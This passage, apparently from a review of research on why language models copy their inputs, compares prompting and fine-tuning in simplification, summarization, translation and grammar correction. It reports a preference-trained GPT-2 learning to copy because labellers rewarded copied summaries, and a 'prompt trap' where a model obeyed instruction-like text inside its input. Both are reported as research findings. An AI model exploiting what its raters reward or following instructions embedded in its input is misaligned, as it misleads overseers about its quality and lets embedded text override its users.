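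Copying also doesn't explain why the prompted Flan-T5 models got higher LENS scores than the fine-tuned ones. The larger model scored 66.3 with its best prompt and 47.9 after fine-tuning, but the prompted version copied only 22% of the sentences. If those copies scored about 60, as BART's did, the sentences it rewrote must have scored higher, at about 68 on average.

Fine-tuning did not always stop copying, either. T5-large copied 22% of the ASSET sentences after fine-tuning and at most 1% with any prompt. On the medical texts, both Pegasus models copied 45% after fine-tuning, even though their training data contained no copies. Most training targets probably still follow the source for most of their length and change it in different places, so copying the next word can be the most likely choice at every step, even if no target is a full copy.

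Prompted T5-large's low copying rates don't mean that it simplified well. Its best SARI score on ASSET, 36.2, was higher than its fine-tuned version's, but the same outputs scored 5.1 on LENS. On the medical texts, prompted T5-large had the highest SARI score of any model, prompted or fine-tuned, at 38.2, but its LENS score was 3.5. The outputs were almost certainly junk, and they scored well on SARI because it rewards deleting the source's words.

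The training data may also explain much of the benefit of fine-tuning. Every target in WikiLarge-Clean was at least 5% shorter than its source, so the models learned to cut something. The prompts did not require cuts, and several called for the opposite. If Cohen and colleagues had trained on the original pairs, which included copies and many targets as long as their sources, the fine-tuned models might have copied more.

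Another problem is that the results depend heavily on effort. Kew and colleagues also prompted Flan-T5-large on ASSET, using three demonstrations from ASSET's own validation set, and it scored 42.2 on SARI. With Cohen and colleagues' three demonstrations it scored 32.6, and their fine-tuned version of the model scored 37.9.

Better fine-tuning would have helped too. MUSS is built on BART-large, like one of Cohen and colleagues' models, but scores 43.6 when trained on WikiLarge. In training, each source sentence is paired with markers for properties of its target, such as relative length. At test time, the developers set the markers to the values that worked best on validation data, for instance to ask for a shorter output. Sheang and Saggion fine-tuned T5-base in 2021 and reached 45.0, according to Chernodub and colleagues, compared with 35.4 for Cohen and colleagues' version.

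Differences in how the models generated text may also have affected copying. Suppose a model gives each next word of the source a probability of 0.8. Always picking the most likely word would copy the entire sentence. Beam search extends this procedure by tracking several likely sequences at once. Kew and colleagues instead sampled words at random from the most likely options. With their settings, the model in this example would copy a 20-word sentence less than one time in ten.

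Cohen and colleagues' experiment shows that small models without instruction tuning often copy when prompted, and that fine-tuning on filtered data can greatly reduce this copying. It provides much weaker evidence about instruction-tuned models and none about large ones, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Larger models in 2023

Kew and colleagues compared a much wider range of models, from 60 million to 176 billion parameters. They gave each model an instruction and three demonstrations. They repeated every test three times because their sampling method gives different outputs on each run. Their main baseline was MUSS, which they ran with additional training data.

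| SARI | ASSET | Med-EASi | Newsela |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, prompted | 47.7 | 40.1 | 37.3 |
| Flan-UL2 (20B), prompted | 42.8 | 35.3 | 40.3 |
| LLaMA (65B), prompted | 38.6 | 37.9 | 38.6 |
| MUSS, fine-tuned | 44.9 | 35.1 | 41.2 |

GPT-3.5 beat MUSS on ASSET and on the medical texts but lost on Newsela, where no prompted model beat MUSS. This may be because Newsela's simplifications follow professional guidelines for particular school grades, which three demonstrations may not convey.

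The researchers examined 300 outputs by hand and found that many open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, preserved the meaning only by copying the input. OpenAI's closed models paraphrased in 75% of their outputs, compared with 23% for the open ones, but these figures imply that only 32 of the 300 outputs came from closed models. The sample was also drawn from systems that ranked highest on one of four scores. Because one of those scores was BERTScore, the sample probably contained more copying than a random one would have.

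Larger models did not clearly copy less. Across the four LLaMA base models, SARI on ASSET fell steadily from 40.7 for the smallest to 38.6 for the largest, while BERTScore rose from 75.5 to 81.6. One would expect this pattern if the larger models made fewer changes, but the study does not report how many outputs were exact copies.

Instruction tuning often helped, but not always. BLOOMZ, the instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, preserved meaning better on ASSET but simplified less. Its SARI was 37.6, compared with 39.7 for BLOOM.

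The hand-checking also showed that FKGL can be misleading. Of the outputs from the five systems that ranked highest on FKGL, only 35% were valid simplifications and 36% contained invented material. For the five systems that ranked highest on LENS, the figures were 77% and 3%.

Human raters in the same period scored a large prompted model above smaller fine-tuned ones. Maddela and colleagues chose 60 long sentences that had appeared on Wikipedia after October 22, 2022, to reduce the chance that a model had seen them in training. Raters gave GPT-3.5 an average of 79.6 with five demonstrations and 75.3 with none. The fine-tuned MUSS got 70.7, a fine-tuned T5 with 3 billion parameters got 65.0, and human writers got about 82. Cohen and colleagues' raters had the opposite preference, but GPT-3.5 was far larger than the fine-tuned systems here, so these ratings don't separate the effect of the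 method from the effect of size.

### Newer models

Recent large models score too high on SARI to be copying often. In tests by Chernodub and colleagues on ASSET, GPT-4o scored 47.7 with a plain instruction and 49.5 with an optimized prompt. The best of the ten human references scored 52.6. Even if the sentences GPT-4o rewrote had scored as well as that reference, it could have copied only about 15% of the sentences and still averaged 47.7. Its rewrites were probably not that good, so it probably copied less than that.

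Searching for a better prompt can matter more than the difference between methods. *PIAST* (2025), another paper on prompt optimization, reports SARI scores on ASSET of 43.8 with a manual instruction and 52.3 with PRL, a rival search method. PRL took 48 hours, and its scores varied by several points between runs. The paper's own method scored higher than PRL and took less time than any other search. Even PRL's score is about the same as that of the best human reference, which may reflect the fitting of prompts to SARI as much as the quality of the text.

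*Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (Wu, Arase and Nagata, 2025) provides a fairer comparison because it prompts and fine-tunes the same instruction-tuned models. One form of fine-tuning used about 2,000 human-written sentence pairs. The other was preference tuning on about 7,000 sentences, with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, picking the best and worst of several simplifications of each sentence. Each cell gives SARI on TurkCorpus, then LENS on ASSET.

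| Model | No demonstrations | With demonstrations | Tuned on human pairs | Tuned on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 35.5 / 68.9 | 42.2 / 70.0 | 36.7 / 69.6 | 43.3 / 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 38.0 / 65.0 | 41.0 / 68.4 | 42.4 / 64.9 | 43.7 / 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 39.2 / 66.9 | 40.7 / 70.0 | 35.4 / 68.4 | 43.7 / 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 38.7 / 68.0 | 42.6 / 66.5 | 40.4 / 68.4 | 43.9 / 70.3 |
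| GPT-5 | 41.2 / 68.1 | 42.2 / 70.7 | – | – |

Few-shot prompting beat fine-tuning on human pairs in six of the eight comparisons. Preference tuning beat few-shot prompting in all eight, though sometimes narrowly, and brought the small models level with GPT-5 or slightly above it. Wu and colleagues report that preference tuning still won even when it used only as many examples as there were human pairs. So weak training data may explain why fine-tuning on human pairs did badly, just as it probably held back the news-summarization models that learned from poor references.

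These prompted models can't have been copying most of the time, since an unchanged copy scores 26.3 SARI on TurkCorpus. Prompting could still make them too cautious. When Wu and colleagues gave the models feedback on their outputs and asked for revisions, the models made fewer useful edits. For Llama 3.1, two rounds of feedback and revision raised SARI on TurkCorpus from 39.2 to 42.8 but lowered LENS on ASSET from 66.9 to 64.0. Cautious edits score well on TurkCorpus because its reference simplifications differ only slightly from the original sentences.

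With whole documents, the same models had the opposite problem and cut too much. On Newsela documents, deletions made up 72% of the edits by Qwen2.5 7B with a plain instruction, compared with 48% of the human writers' edits. Preference tuning lowered the model's share to 53%.

Two other results from 2026 favour prompting. *Evaluating Small Decoder-Only Language Models for Grammar Correction and Text Simplification* (2026) found that large prompted models scored far above small fine-tuned ones on ASSET, but only slightly above the same small models without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had evidently lowered their SARI. At SimpleText 2026, a competition on simplifying biomedical text, the best sentence-level entry used Claude Sonnet 4 and scored 47.4, according to *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026).

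Smaller instruction-tuned models can still copy their inputs. *CardiffNLP at CLEARS-2025* (2025) used prompts to simplify Spanish text and found that Llama 3.2 kept returning the original sentence, even after many prompt revisions. The model also sometimes answered in English or returned one of the demonstrations. The team switched to Gemma 3, which followed the instructions better and performed at least as well throughout.

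Some copies come from the set-up rather than the model. Hofmann and colleagues marked difficult terms with square brackets and told the models to replace or explain them. But 3,473 of their 9,160 texts contained no marked terms, so a model that followed the instruction literally would have returned those 38% unchanged.

Their system also submitted the original text whenever a model failed twice to return an answer in the right format. With the same prompt, this happened 1,550 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 21 times for GPT-4.1 nano. Gemini scored 25.1 on SARI and GPT-4.1 nano scored 39.6. The substituted copies probably account for only three or four points of that difference, but an identical ratio, the share of outputs that match their inputs, would have counted all 1,550 as copying by the model.

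Copying the input is sometimes correct. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025), which used a language model to simplify web pages, lists passages that the model returned with the same wording. One, already easy to read, explains that an earthworm's home "can be called a factory". Another is an unfinished announcement of a talk that contains nothing to simplify. The identical ratio counts both as failures, so it overstates the copying problem on any test set with many sentences that need no change.

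## Copying in summarization, translation and correction

The evidence from summarization and translation doesn't show that prompted models copy more than fine-tuned ones. If prompting itself made models copy, the difference should appear on these tasks as well as in simplification. How much a model copies often depends more on what it learned from its training data and what its raters rewarded than on whether it was prompted or fine-tuned.

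### GPT-3 and the news

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared three models on 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles, all from 2022, so the models were unlikely to have been trained on them.

The prompted model was an instruction-tuned GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Its prompt was the article followed by an instruction to summarize it, in three sentences for CNN articles and one for BBC articles. One version of BRIO was fine-tuned on the CNN/DM dataset and another on XSum's BBC articles. The third model, T0, was trained on both datasets and many other tasks.

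The table shows what share of the two-word sequences in each model's summaries did not occur in the article, and how often readers voted the model's summary the best.

| | CNN: novel 2-grams | CNN: voted best | BBC: novel 2-grams | BBC: voted best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, prompted | 40.7% | 58% | 42.3% | 57% |
| BRIO, fine-tuned | 36.2% | 36% | 61.2% | 20% |
| T0, trained on many tasks | 45.2% | 8% | 66.7% | 30% |
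| The datasets' own references | 54.3% | – | 82.4% | – |

GPT-3 copied slightly less than BRIO on CNN articles and much more on BBC articles. Its rate barely changed between the two, while BRIO's and T0's changed by more than 20 points, in the same direction as the rates in their training references. This suggests that fine-tuning moves a model's copying rate toward that of its references, while a prompted model keeps its own rate.

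The match is loose, though, since both versions of BRIO used about 20 points less new wording than their references. For the BBC, this may be partly because Goyal and colleagues gave BRIO whole articles, including the opening sentences that XSum removes and uses as references. BRIO could therefore copy a sentence that would have been missing from the input during training.

That change also caused BRIO to produce very poor output for about 30% of the BBC articles. The researchers replaced these outputs by hand, either with another of BRIO's candidate summaries or with a new one written after they removed the opening sentence. BRIO's BBC figures therefore include these replacements.

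In Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues' comparison, another instruction-tuned GPT-3 copied far more than the freelance writers did, with a density of 12.1 compared with 2.07 for the writers.

Three readers chose the best and worst summary of each article by their own standards. GPT-3 won clearly on both the CNN and BBC articles, although all three readers chose it as best for fewer than 30% of the articles. Copying does not explain their votes. GPT-3 copied the most on the BBC articles, while T0 copied the least on the CNN articles and was voted worst on 67% of them. The readers' written comments were mostly about other things, such as T0's short CNN summaries and the false or misleading statements in BRIO's BBC summaries.

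Fine-tuned models can also repeat their prompts. Goyal and colleagues tested CTRLSum, a version of BART fine-tuned to write summaries about a chosen topic. When they asked it who was a defendant or under investigation in an article, it wrote a general summary and then repeated the question.

### Rouge and other automatic scores

The readers' favourite did badly on Rouge, the standard family of scores for summaries. Rouge-1 and Rouge-2 count the single words and two-word sequences that a summary shares with a reference. Rouge-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that list has length L, then

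precision = L ÷ (words in the summary)

recall = L ÷ (words in the reference)

Rouge-L is the F1 of these two fractions, and papers usually report it multiplied by 100. Suppose the reference is "Storm closes schools across northern Scotland". The summary "Schools across Scotland are closed by a storm" shares only "schools across Scotland" with it in the same order. Its precision is 3/8, its recall is 3/6 and its Rouge-L score is 43. The false summary "Storm closes airports across northern Scotland" shares five of its six words with the reference in the same order and scores 83.

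A fine-tuned model has an advantage on this kind of score because it has learned the wording and length of the references. On Rouge-L, GPT-3 trailed BRIO by 6.7 points on CNN, 11.1 on Daily Mail and 20.4 on XSum. (Goyal and colleagues describe the gap as about 7 points on average, but these figures from their own results are mostly larger.) Earlier research had suggested that people would fairly reliably prefer the higher-scoring system when the gap was 5 points or more. The scores came from 500 older test articles per dataset rather than the ones the readers saw, but that difference is unlikely to explain why the readers' preferences were the complete reverse of the scores.

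T0's results support the same explanation. It had higher Rouge-L scores than GPT-3 on the three datasets it was trained on, and a slightly lower score on Newsroom, the one it wasn't trained on.

Scores that compare the summary only with the article, without using references, had a different bias and tended to favour copying. BRIO scored higher than GPT-3 for CNN and Daily Mail on two such measures of general quality, SUPERT and BLANC. GPT-3 scored higher on XSum, the only dataset where it used less new wording than BRIO. GPT-3 also tended to get low automatic fact-checking scores outside XSum, even though the researchers rarely found factual errors when they read its summaries.

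Either type of score can therefore bias a comparison of prompting and fine-tuning. Rouge favours models trained on the references, and the alternatives can favour models that copy more.

### When raters reward copying

An older experiment is a better test of the method itself, because every version of the model started from the same weights. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarize CNN/DM articles and Reddit posts. The Reddit dataset is called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), after the label people put on summaries of their own posts.

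The prompted version saw the text followed by "TL;DR:". A second version was fine-tuned on the datasets' reference summaries in the usual way. A third learned from human preferences instead:

1. The model wrote four summaries of a text, and a paid labeller picked the best.
2. A second model, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the summaries that labellers picked.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the first model to write summaries with higher scores.
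4. Labellers then compared summaries from the updated model, the researchers retrained the reward model, and the process continued until there were about 60,000 choices.

In the third step, the model was trained to maximise

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) ÷ ρ(y | x))

Here r is the reward model's score for summary y of text x, π is the model being trained, and ρ is the original GPT-2. The second term penalizes π for diverging too far from ρ, and β sets the strength of that penalty.

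A fourth version went through ordinary fine-tuning, then preference training. The table shows how often each version began its summary with the first three words of the source, a rough sign of copying. It also shows how many of 30 summaries the researchers judged accurate. Each cell gives the figure for TL;DR, then CNN/DM.

| Version of GPT-2 | Same first three words as source | Accurate summaries out of 30 |
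|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 1.3% / 10.4% | 6 / 6 |
| Fine-tuned on references | 1.5% / 9.4% | 8 / 19 |
| Fine-tuned on references, then preferences | 7.9% / 16.6% | 11 / 20 |
| Trained on preferences only | 28.3% / 77.6% | 26 / 29 |
| Human references | 0.6% / 5.1% | – |

The version trained only on preferences copied whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% on CNN/DM. When ordinary fine-tuning came before preference training, the rates were 6% and 30%. The prompted version used the most new wording, but much of what it wrote was false. The two versions that had learned from references also paraphrased badly, often swapping names or running separate sentences together.

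The preference-trained model copied selectively, usually skipping openings that contained no relevant information, such as a greeting at the start of a Reddit post. When a post began with a word like "hi" or "okay", the model copied the post's first three words only 0.2% of the time.

Ziegler and colleagues told the labellers to penalize inaccurate and repetitive summaries but gave them no instructions about copying. The original GPT-2 sometimes copied sentences from the article, and those summaries tended to be accurate because a copied sentence is usually still true. Labellers would have picked them more often, the reward model would have learned to score them highly, and training would have made them more common.

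Another result suggests that some labellers were less careful than that explanation implies. They preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written reference on 97% of TL;DR posts and 89% of CNN/DM articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers mainly checked whether summaries were copied, which is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is correct. They say that their system of collecting labels during training made this harder to catch. On TL;DR, the researchers agreed with the labellers' choices only 46% of the time, where random guessing among four summaries would give 25%.

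On CNN/DM, labellers chose the preference-trained model's summary for 80% of the articles, even though that model scored lower on Rouge-L (33.3) than the one fine-tuned on reference summaries (36.7).

The results for prompting are weak evidence about current models, since GPT-2 was a small base model and "TL;DR:" is hardly an instruction. The results for preference training are more relevant, because chat models usually go through some form of it. A prompted chat model's copying may therefore partly reflect what its raters liked. The effect depends on the judges and their instructions. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, where a large model was the judge, preference tuning improved simplification.

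### Newer models and scientific papers

Prompted models from 2025 still stay closer to the source than expert writers do, but most of their wording is new. *Not too long do read*, from December 2025, used one- or two-sentence summaries that researchers had written of papers they cited in their review articles. The test set paired 35,621 of these summaries with the cited papers' abstracts, and five open-weight models wrote their own summary for each pair. Each prompt contained five demonstrations and the length of the human summary.

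| | Novel 2-grams | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 73.8% | 60 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 77.1% | 29 |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 80.7% | 153 |
| gpt-oss | 80.9% | 62 |
| Llama 4 | 81.6% | 43 |
| Researchers | 86.3% | 25 |

The gap between models and people is 5 to 13 points. Some of it may arise because the models saw only the abstract, while the researchers had probably read the whole paper and could use words from anywhere in it. The models also wrote more than the researchers, sometimes because they got stuck repeating text. A few very long outputs inflate Qwen3's average of 153 words.

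The models' summaries used new wording but were harder to read than the original abstracts. Their Flesch-Kincaid grade levels ranged from 18.1 to 23.8, compared with 16.2 for the abstracts and 15.3 for the researchers' summaries, probably because the models wrote long sentences full of technical terms.

The models also occasionally copied from the demonstrations. For each summary, the study measured the share of three-word sequences that also occurred in the five demonstrations. For every model, at least 86% of summaries shared no sequences with the demonstrations, and at most about 1% shared more than a tenth of theirs. A few copied far more, including one from DeepSeek-R1 that consisted entirely of sequences from the demonstrations. Such copying raises the novelty score, because the score compares a summary only with its own abstract, but it was too rare here to affect the averages.

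The study did not fine-tune any model on its summaries, so it cannot show whether prompting caused the gap. The earlier results suggest that fine-tuning on these references would produce more new wording, as it did for BRIO on XSum. But a model trained to sound like someone who has read the full paper might also invent details that the abstract doesn't contain.

### Untranslated text

In translation, copying is almost always wrong and fairly easy to detect, because the output should be in another language. Researchers usually run a program that identifies the language of each output and report the share that are in the wrong language. This share includes other failures as well as copies.

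In *Prompting Large Language Model for Machine Translation*, Zhang, Haddow and Birch (2023) describe several of these failures in GLM-130B, a base model trained on Chinese and English. In one translation from Chinese, the model left the name of a national park office in Chinese characters in the middle of an English sentence. In another, the source text ended with "Translate from English to Chinese:", and the model copied that phrase instead of translating it. They call this a "prompt trap", since the model has no reliable way to distinguish the user's instructions from text that looks like instructions.

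The paper shows how much GLM-130B's translation scores depended on the prompt, though it does not count how often the model copied. The researchers scored translations with COMET, a model trained to predict human ratings. The version they used can give negative scores. Without demonstrations, a plain format that named the two languages, "English: … Chinese:", averaged 38.8, while a format that put the source first and then asked for a translation from one language to the other averaged −113.8.

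A model can produce output in the wrong language without copying its input. Xu, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*, prompted the 13-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 for a Russian translation of a sentence about charging an e-reader. The output was an English comment voting to close the question because it was "not about programming". The model had evidently treated the prompt as a post on a programming forum, which is the problem with base models that Chan and colleagues describe.

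The effect on the model's scores was large. Xu and colleagues used BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many of a translation's one- to four-word sequences also occur in a reference translation, and penalizes translations that are too short. Translating from English to Czech, the model scored 0.9 with a plain English prompt, 20.8 with a prompt in Czech and 20.9 with five demonstrations. The smaller 7-billion-parameter version scored 16.0 with the plain prompt, so a larger model can be harder to prompt.

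After training, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 32.4. The training did more than elicit an ability the model already had, because it included up to 12 billion tokens of ordinary text, mostly in the languages the model would translate into. Xu and colleagues measured the effects of ordinary text and translations separately for the 7-billion-parameter model, averaging over translation from English into five languages. The model scored 13.9 when prompted, 22.2 after training on translations alone, 26.4 after ordinary text alone, and 29.9 after both. Much of the final gain therefore came from learning the languages better.

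*Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model* (Bawden and Yvon, 2023) has the best counts for a prompted model. It tested BLOOM, a base model with 176 billion parameters, and counted outputs that were still in the source language.

| Direction | No demonstrations | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| English to Hindi | 19.0% | 1.9% |
| English to French | 6.0% | 1.1% |
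| French to English | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Hindi to English | 1.2% | 0.1% |

A single demonstration removed most of the problem, which was worst in translation into Hindi, a language that made up 0.7% of BLOOM's training data. BLOOM had a second failing, not included in these counts. It often translated the sentence correctly and then kept writing, for instance by adding Spanish, German and Italian versions. On one set of Hindi sentences, cutting everything after the first translation raised BLOOM's BLEU score from 3.4 to 30.2.

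Bawden and Yvon also tested mT0, a multilingual model trained to follow instructions. Without demonstrations, it beat BLOOM in most of their comparisons, but adding one demonstration lowered its score on every dataset and in every translation direction. From English to French, for example, its score fell from 29.3 to 25.2 on a set of news articles.

### Translation models that ignore the instruction

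Fine-tuning does not reliably solve the problem. *Building Accurate Translation-Tailored LLMs with Language Aware Instruction Tuning* (Zan, Shen and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on translations to and from English, then tested it on language pairs it had not seen in training. One version trained on about 51,000 sentence pairs in English, German and Chinese and was tested on ten new directions, such as English to Czech and French to German. Another trained on 12,000 pairs that also included Korean and was tested on translating directly between German, Chinese and Korean.

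| Share of outputs in the wrong language | First test (10 directions) | Second test (6 directions) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, prompted | 83.0% | 99.8% |
| Fine-tuned on translations | 41.9% | 92.5% |
| Fine-tuned, with one demonstration | 40.0% | 20.5% |
| Fine-tuned, with five demonstrations | 37.7% | 24.8% |
| Fine-tuned, then trained on mismatched instructions | 12.0% | 0.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning halved the error rate in the first test and barely changed it in the second, while demonstrations did the reverse. When translating between French and German, the fine-tuned model used the wrong language 93.8% of the time in one direction and 99.5% in the other.

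Zan and colleagues argue that the model had not learned to pay attention to the language named in the instruction. Their solution was a short second round of training. They took a correct example, such as a German sentence with its English translation, and replaced the instruction with a wrong one, such as a request for Chinese. The model kept learning from correct examples, but the loss gained a term for the altered ones:

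−log(1 − P(y | wrong instruction, x))

This term is large when the model gives translation y a high probability despite the wrong instruction, so training lowers that probability. A hundred training steps reduced the French–German error rates to 1.2% and 2.2%. BLEU rose from 4.4 to 30.1 in one direction and from 3.3 to 23.3 in the other.

The second round used no French text, so it could hardly have taught the model French. The model must already have been able to translate between the two languages, but fine-tuning had failed to bring this out. A low score after fine-tuning can therefore understate a model's ability, just as a low score after prompting can. The method had less effect on English-to-Japanese translation, where 88.6% of outputs were still in the wrong language. Zan and colleagues suggest that LLaMA's vocabulary represents Japanese poorly.

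Models built only for translation also copy their inputs. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) reports that the French-to-German outputs a multilingual translation model had left in French scored an average of 85.3 on BLEU against their source sentences, so most were near-copies. Wider beam searches, which keep more candidates, made this copying more common.

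Copying can still be very rare in translation. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, tested two dedicated translation models in 57 translation directions. Each model produced 57,684 outputs, of which 55 from one model and 63 from the other were in the source language, or about 0.1% for each.

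They had more trouble with Llama 2 Chat, an instruction-tuned model that they prompted to translate from English. It often answered in English, even when the prompt included a demonstration. As the model generates each token, their remedy lowers the score of any candidate that would also be likely if the instruction had asked for English. For German, this reduced the number of English answers but raised the average chrF score only from 52.3 to 52.9, so English answers probably affected a fairly small share of sentences.

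Some later systems did far worse. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) reports that LLaMAX, a translation system based on a large language model, failed to produce the right language for more than 99% of sentences when translating into Turkish and Japanese. GemmaX2 failed on more than 70% of sentences into Japanese, Czech and Turkish, although it had the best quality scores in the study. The study removed invalid translations before reporting its main scores, so those scores cover only the sentences a system did translate. Failure on almost every sentence in a language suggests a fault in the prompt or set-up more than a tendency to copy.

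Partial copying is harder to judge because some words should stay as they are. *Towards English - Mizo Legal Machine Translation* (2026) compared a fine-tuned model's translations into Mizo, a language of northeast India, with a human translator's in 230 passages containing legal terms. The model left only 4 passages, or 1.7%, entirely in English. In another 50 it kept an English term, such as "evidence", that the translator had put into Mizo, and in 19 it translated a term that the translator had left in English. Counting only fully copied passages would have missed nearly all of these errors.

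### Grammar correction

This problem is most severe in grammar correction, because most words in a learner's sentence are usually fine. If the sentence has no mistakes, an unchanged copy is the correct answer. The identical ratio is therefore useless unless we know how many of the sentences needed correcting.

The usual score, F0.5, is based on individual edits. Precision is the share of a model's edits that are right, and recall is the share of the necessary edits that it makes:

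F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

The formula gives precision more weight than recall. On a paragraph with five mistakes, a model that fixes three and changes nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, and scores 0.88. A model that fixes all five but also makes five unnecessary changes has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and scores 0.56.

When a chat model is told to "correct this text", the instruction could mean fixing only the definite errors or making the whole passage read well, and a helpful editor might do either. The prompt has to specify how much to leave unchanged, whereas a fine-tuned model learns this from its training pairs.

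But prompting can also lead to too few edits, as it did when Qwen3-8B used the prompt optimized for Gemini in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*. You can't tell from an F0.5 score alone whether a model made too few edits or too many. In the paragraph with five mistakes, a model that fixes one and changes nothing else scores 0.56, the same as the model that made five unnecessary changes.

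## Why language models copy from their prompts

A model may copy its input because its training rewarded copying, because its internal mechanisms make copying easy, or because the prompt doesn't make clear which task to do. These explanations work at different levels, so more than one can be true of the same model, but they lead to different predictions about which models copy and what makes them stop.

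### Training that rewards copying

BART is the clearest case because its developers trained it to restore damaged text. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, describe the procedure for the large version:

1. Take a passage and cut out short runs of tokens, about 30% of the text in total, leaving one mask symbol in place of each run.
2. Shuffle the sentences.
3. Give the damaged passage to the part of the network that reads, and train the part that writes to produce the original.

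During pretraining, about 70% of the tokens reach BART undamaged, and the correct output for each is the same token. A test sentence for simplification has no gaps to fill and nothing to reorder, so its restored version is the same sentence. Lewis and colleagues note that summarization involves copying information from the input and manipulating it, which is close to what BART does in pretraining.

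If this explanation is right, BART should copy whatever the instruction says, and it did so with ten of the eleven prompts that Cohen and colleagues tried. It should also reproduce the instruction itself, as it seems to have done with the three demonstrations. BART-base's copying rate on ASSET also fell as the instruction got longer, from 93% with one word to 90% with 15 words and 70–77% with 22 words. Writing out a longer instruction first would have used up more of the 64 tokens allowed for each output. (This reading assumes that the researchers removed the instruction from the output before checking for a match.)

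Fine-tuning replaces the restoration objective with a new one, which would explain why BART almost stopped copying after it.

A restoration objective can't be the only cause of copying, because Pegasus sometimes copies its input too. According to *Few-Shot Text Generation with Pattern-Exploiting Training* (2020), Pegasus's pretraining removes whole sentences from a document and teaches the model to write the missing ones. The right output is text that the input lacks, so this training should reward copying very little. Yet prompted Pegasus-large copied most of the ASSET sentences with four of the eleven prompts, though it copied none with the other seven.

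Most current models learn by predicting the next token, and copying helps them do this because text often repeats itself. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular pretraining dataset, appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token stretch. This figure overstates how much copying helps, since many of these tokens are common words such as "the".

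Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, used a stricter count that included a token only if it had already followed the same preceding token earlier in the text. For example, the second time a text mentions "the Dursleys", a model could get the name right by looking back at what followed "the" before. In their training data, 31.7% of tokens met this condition.

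They then tested whether this reward causes copying. They trained two billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, but in one, repeated tokens did not count towards the loss. They gave each model a string of 25 random tokens, followed by the first 24 again, and checked whether it predicted the last one. The altered model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

Learning from fewer tokens does not explain why the altered model repeated the strings so poorly. The researchers trained a control model that left out the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model repeated the strings with 93.7% accuracy, the control with 93.5% and the altered model with 13.3%.

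The altered model could still learn from demonstrations. On 34 tasks that generally require an answer from outside the prompt, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. But in some of these tasks, the right answer appeared in one of the demonstrations. With those demonstrations removed, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the altered one rose to 22.1%. The ordinary model evidently got some answers by copying, and it probably also copied when the demonstrations didn't contain the right answer.

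This is the strongest evidence that training causes copying, because the researchers changed the reward and kept nearly everything else the same. However, they removed the cases where copying is right and kept those where it is wrong, so the altered training may have actively discouraged copying. Consistent with this, the altered model got worse at repeating natural text as training went on. The main results also come from only one training run per condition.

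Training on ordinary text rewards copying, which explains why language models in general learn to copy, but not why the same model copies with one prompt and rewrites with another, as Flan-T5 did.

### Induction heads

Attention heads do much of the work of copying. The best-understood kind is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021 in very small models and Olsson and colleagues studied further in 2022. Suppose the text so far is "blue kettle seven spoons blue". An induction head works together with a head in an earlier layer, as Şahin and colleagues explain:

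1. The earlier head stores, at each position, which token came just before. At "kettle" it stores "blue".
2. The current token is the second "blue". The induction head looks for a position where the stored token is "blue", and finds "kettle".
3. It raises the probability that "kettle" comes next.
4. If the model writes "kettle", the same steps lead to "seven", and then to "spoons".

The model doesn't need to have seen these words together before, so the procedure works on random tokens too. In simplification, if the output begins "The economic" and the source contains the same words followed by "downturn", the model can copy "downturn" next. Each copied word provides the match for the next one, so induction heads should produce long unbroken fragments, which give a summary or simplification a high density.

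Pretraining appears to strengthen these heads in particular. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) gave Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters short strings of letters and digits. The models had to copy each string forwards or backwards, or find the character just after or just before a given one. In theory the two directions are equally hard for transformers, but every model did better going forwards. The researchers trace the gap to induction circuits that are stronger than the equivalent circuits for going backwards. Fine-tuning on the tasks removed the gap where, in theory, a model can learn a method that works at any length. The gap may arise because documents often repeat phrases forwards and almost never backwards.

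### The dual-route model

An induction head that copies one token at a time would be little help in translation or paraphrase, which express the same meaning in different words. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models also have heads that copy whole words or names, which they call concept induction heads. They call the ordinary kind token induction heads.

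The name of the model comes from psychology. According to one theory, people read both by converting letters to sounds and by recognizing whole words. A patient who could no longer convert letters to sounds after a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

To find the concept heads, Feucht and colleagues used words that a model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". The test went as follows:

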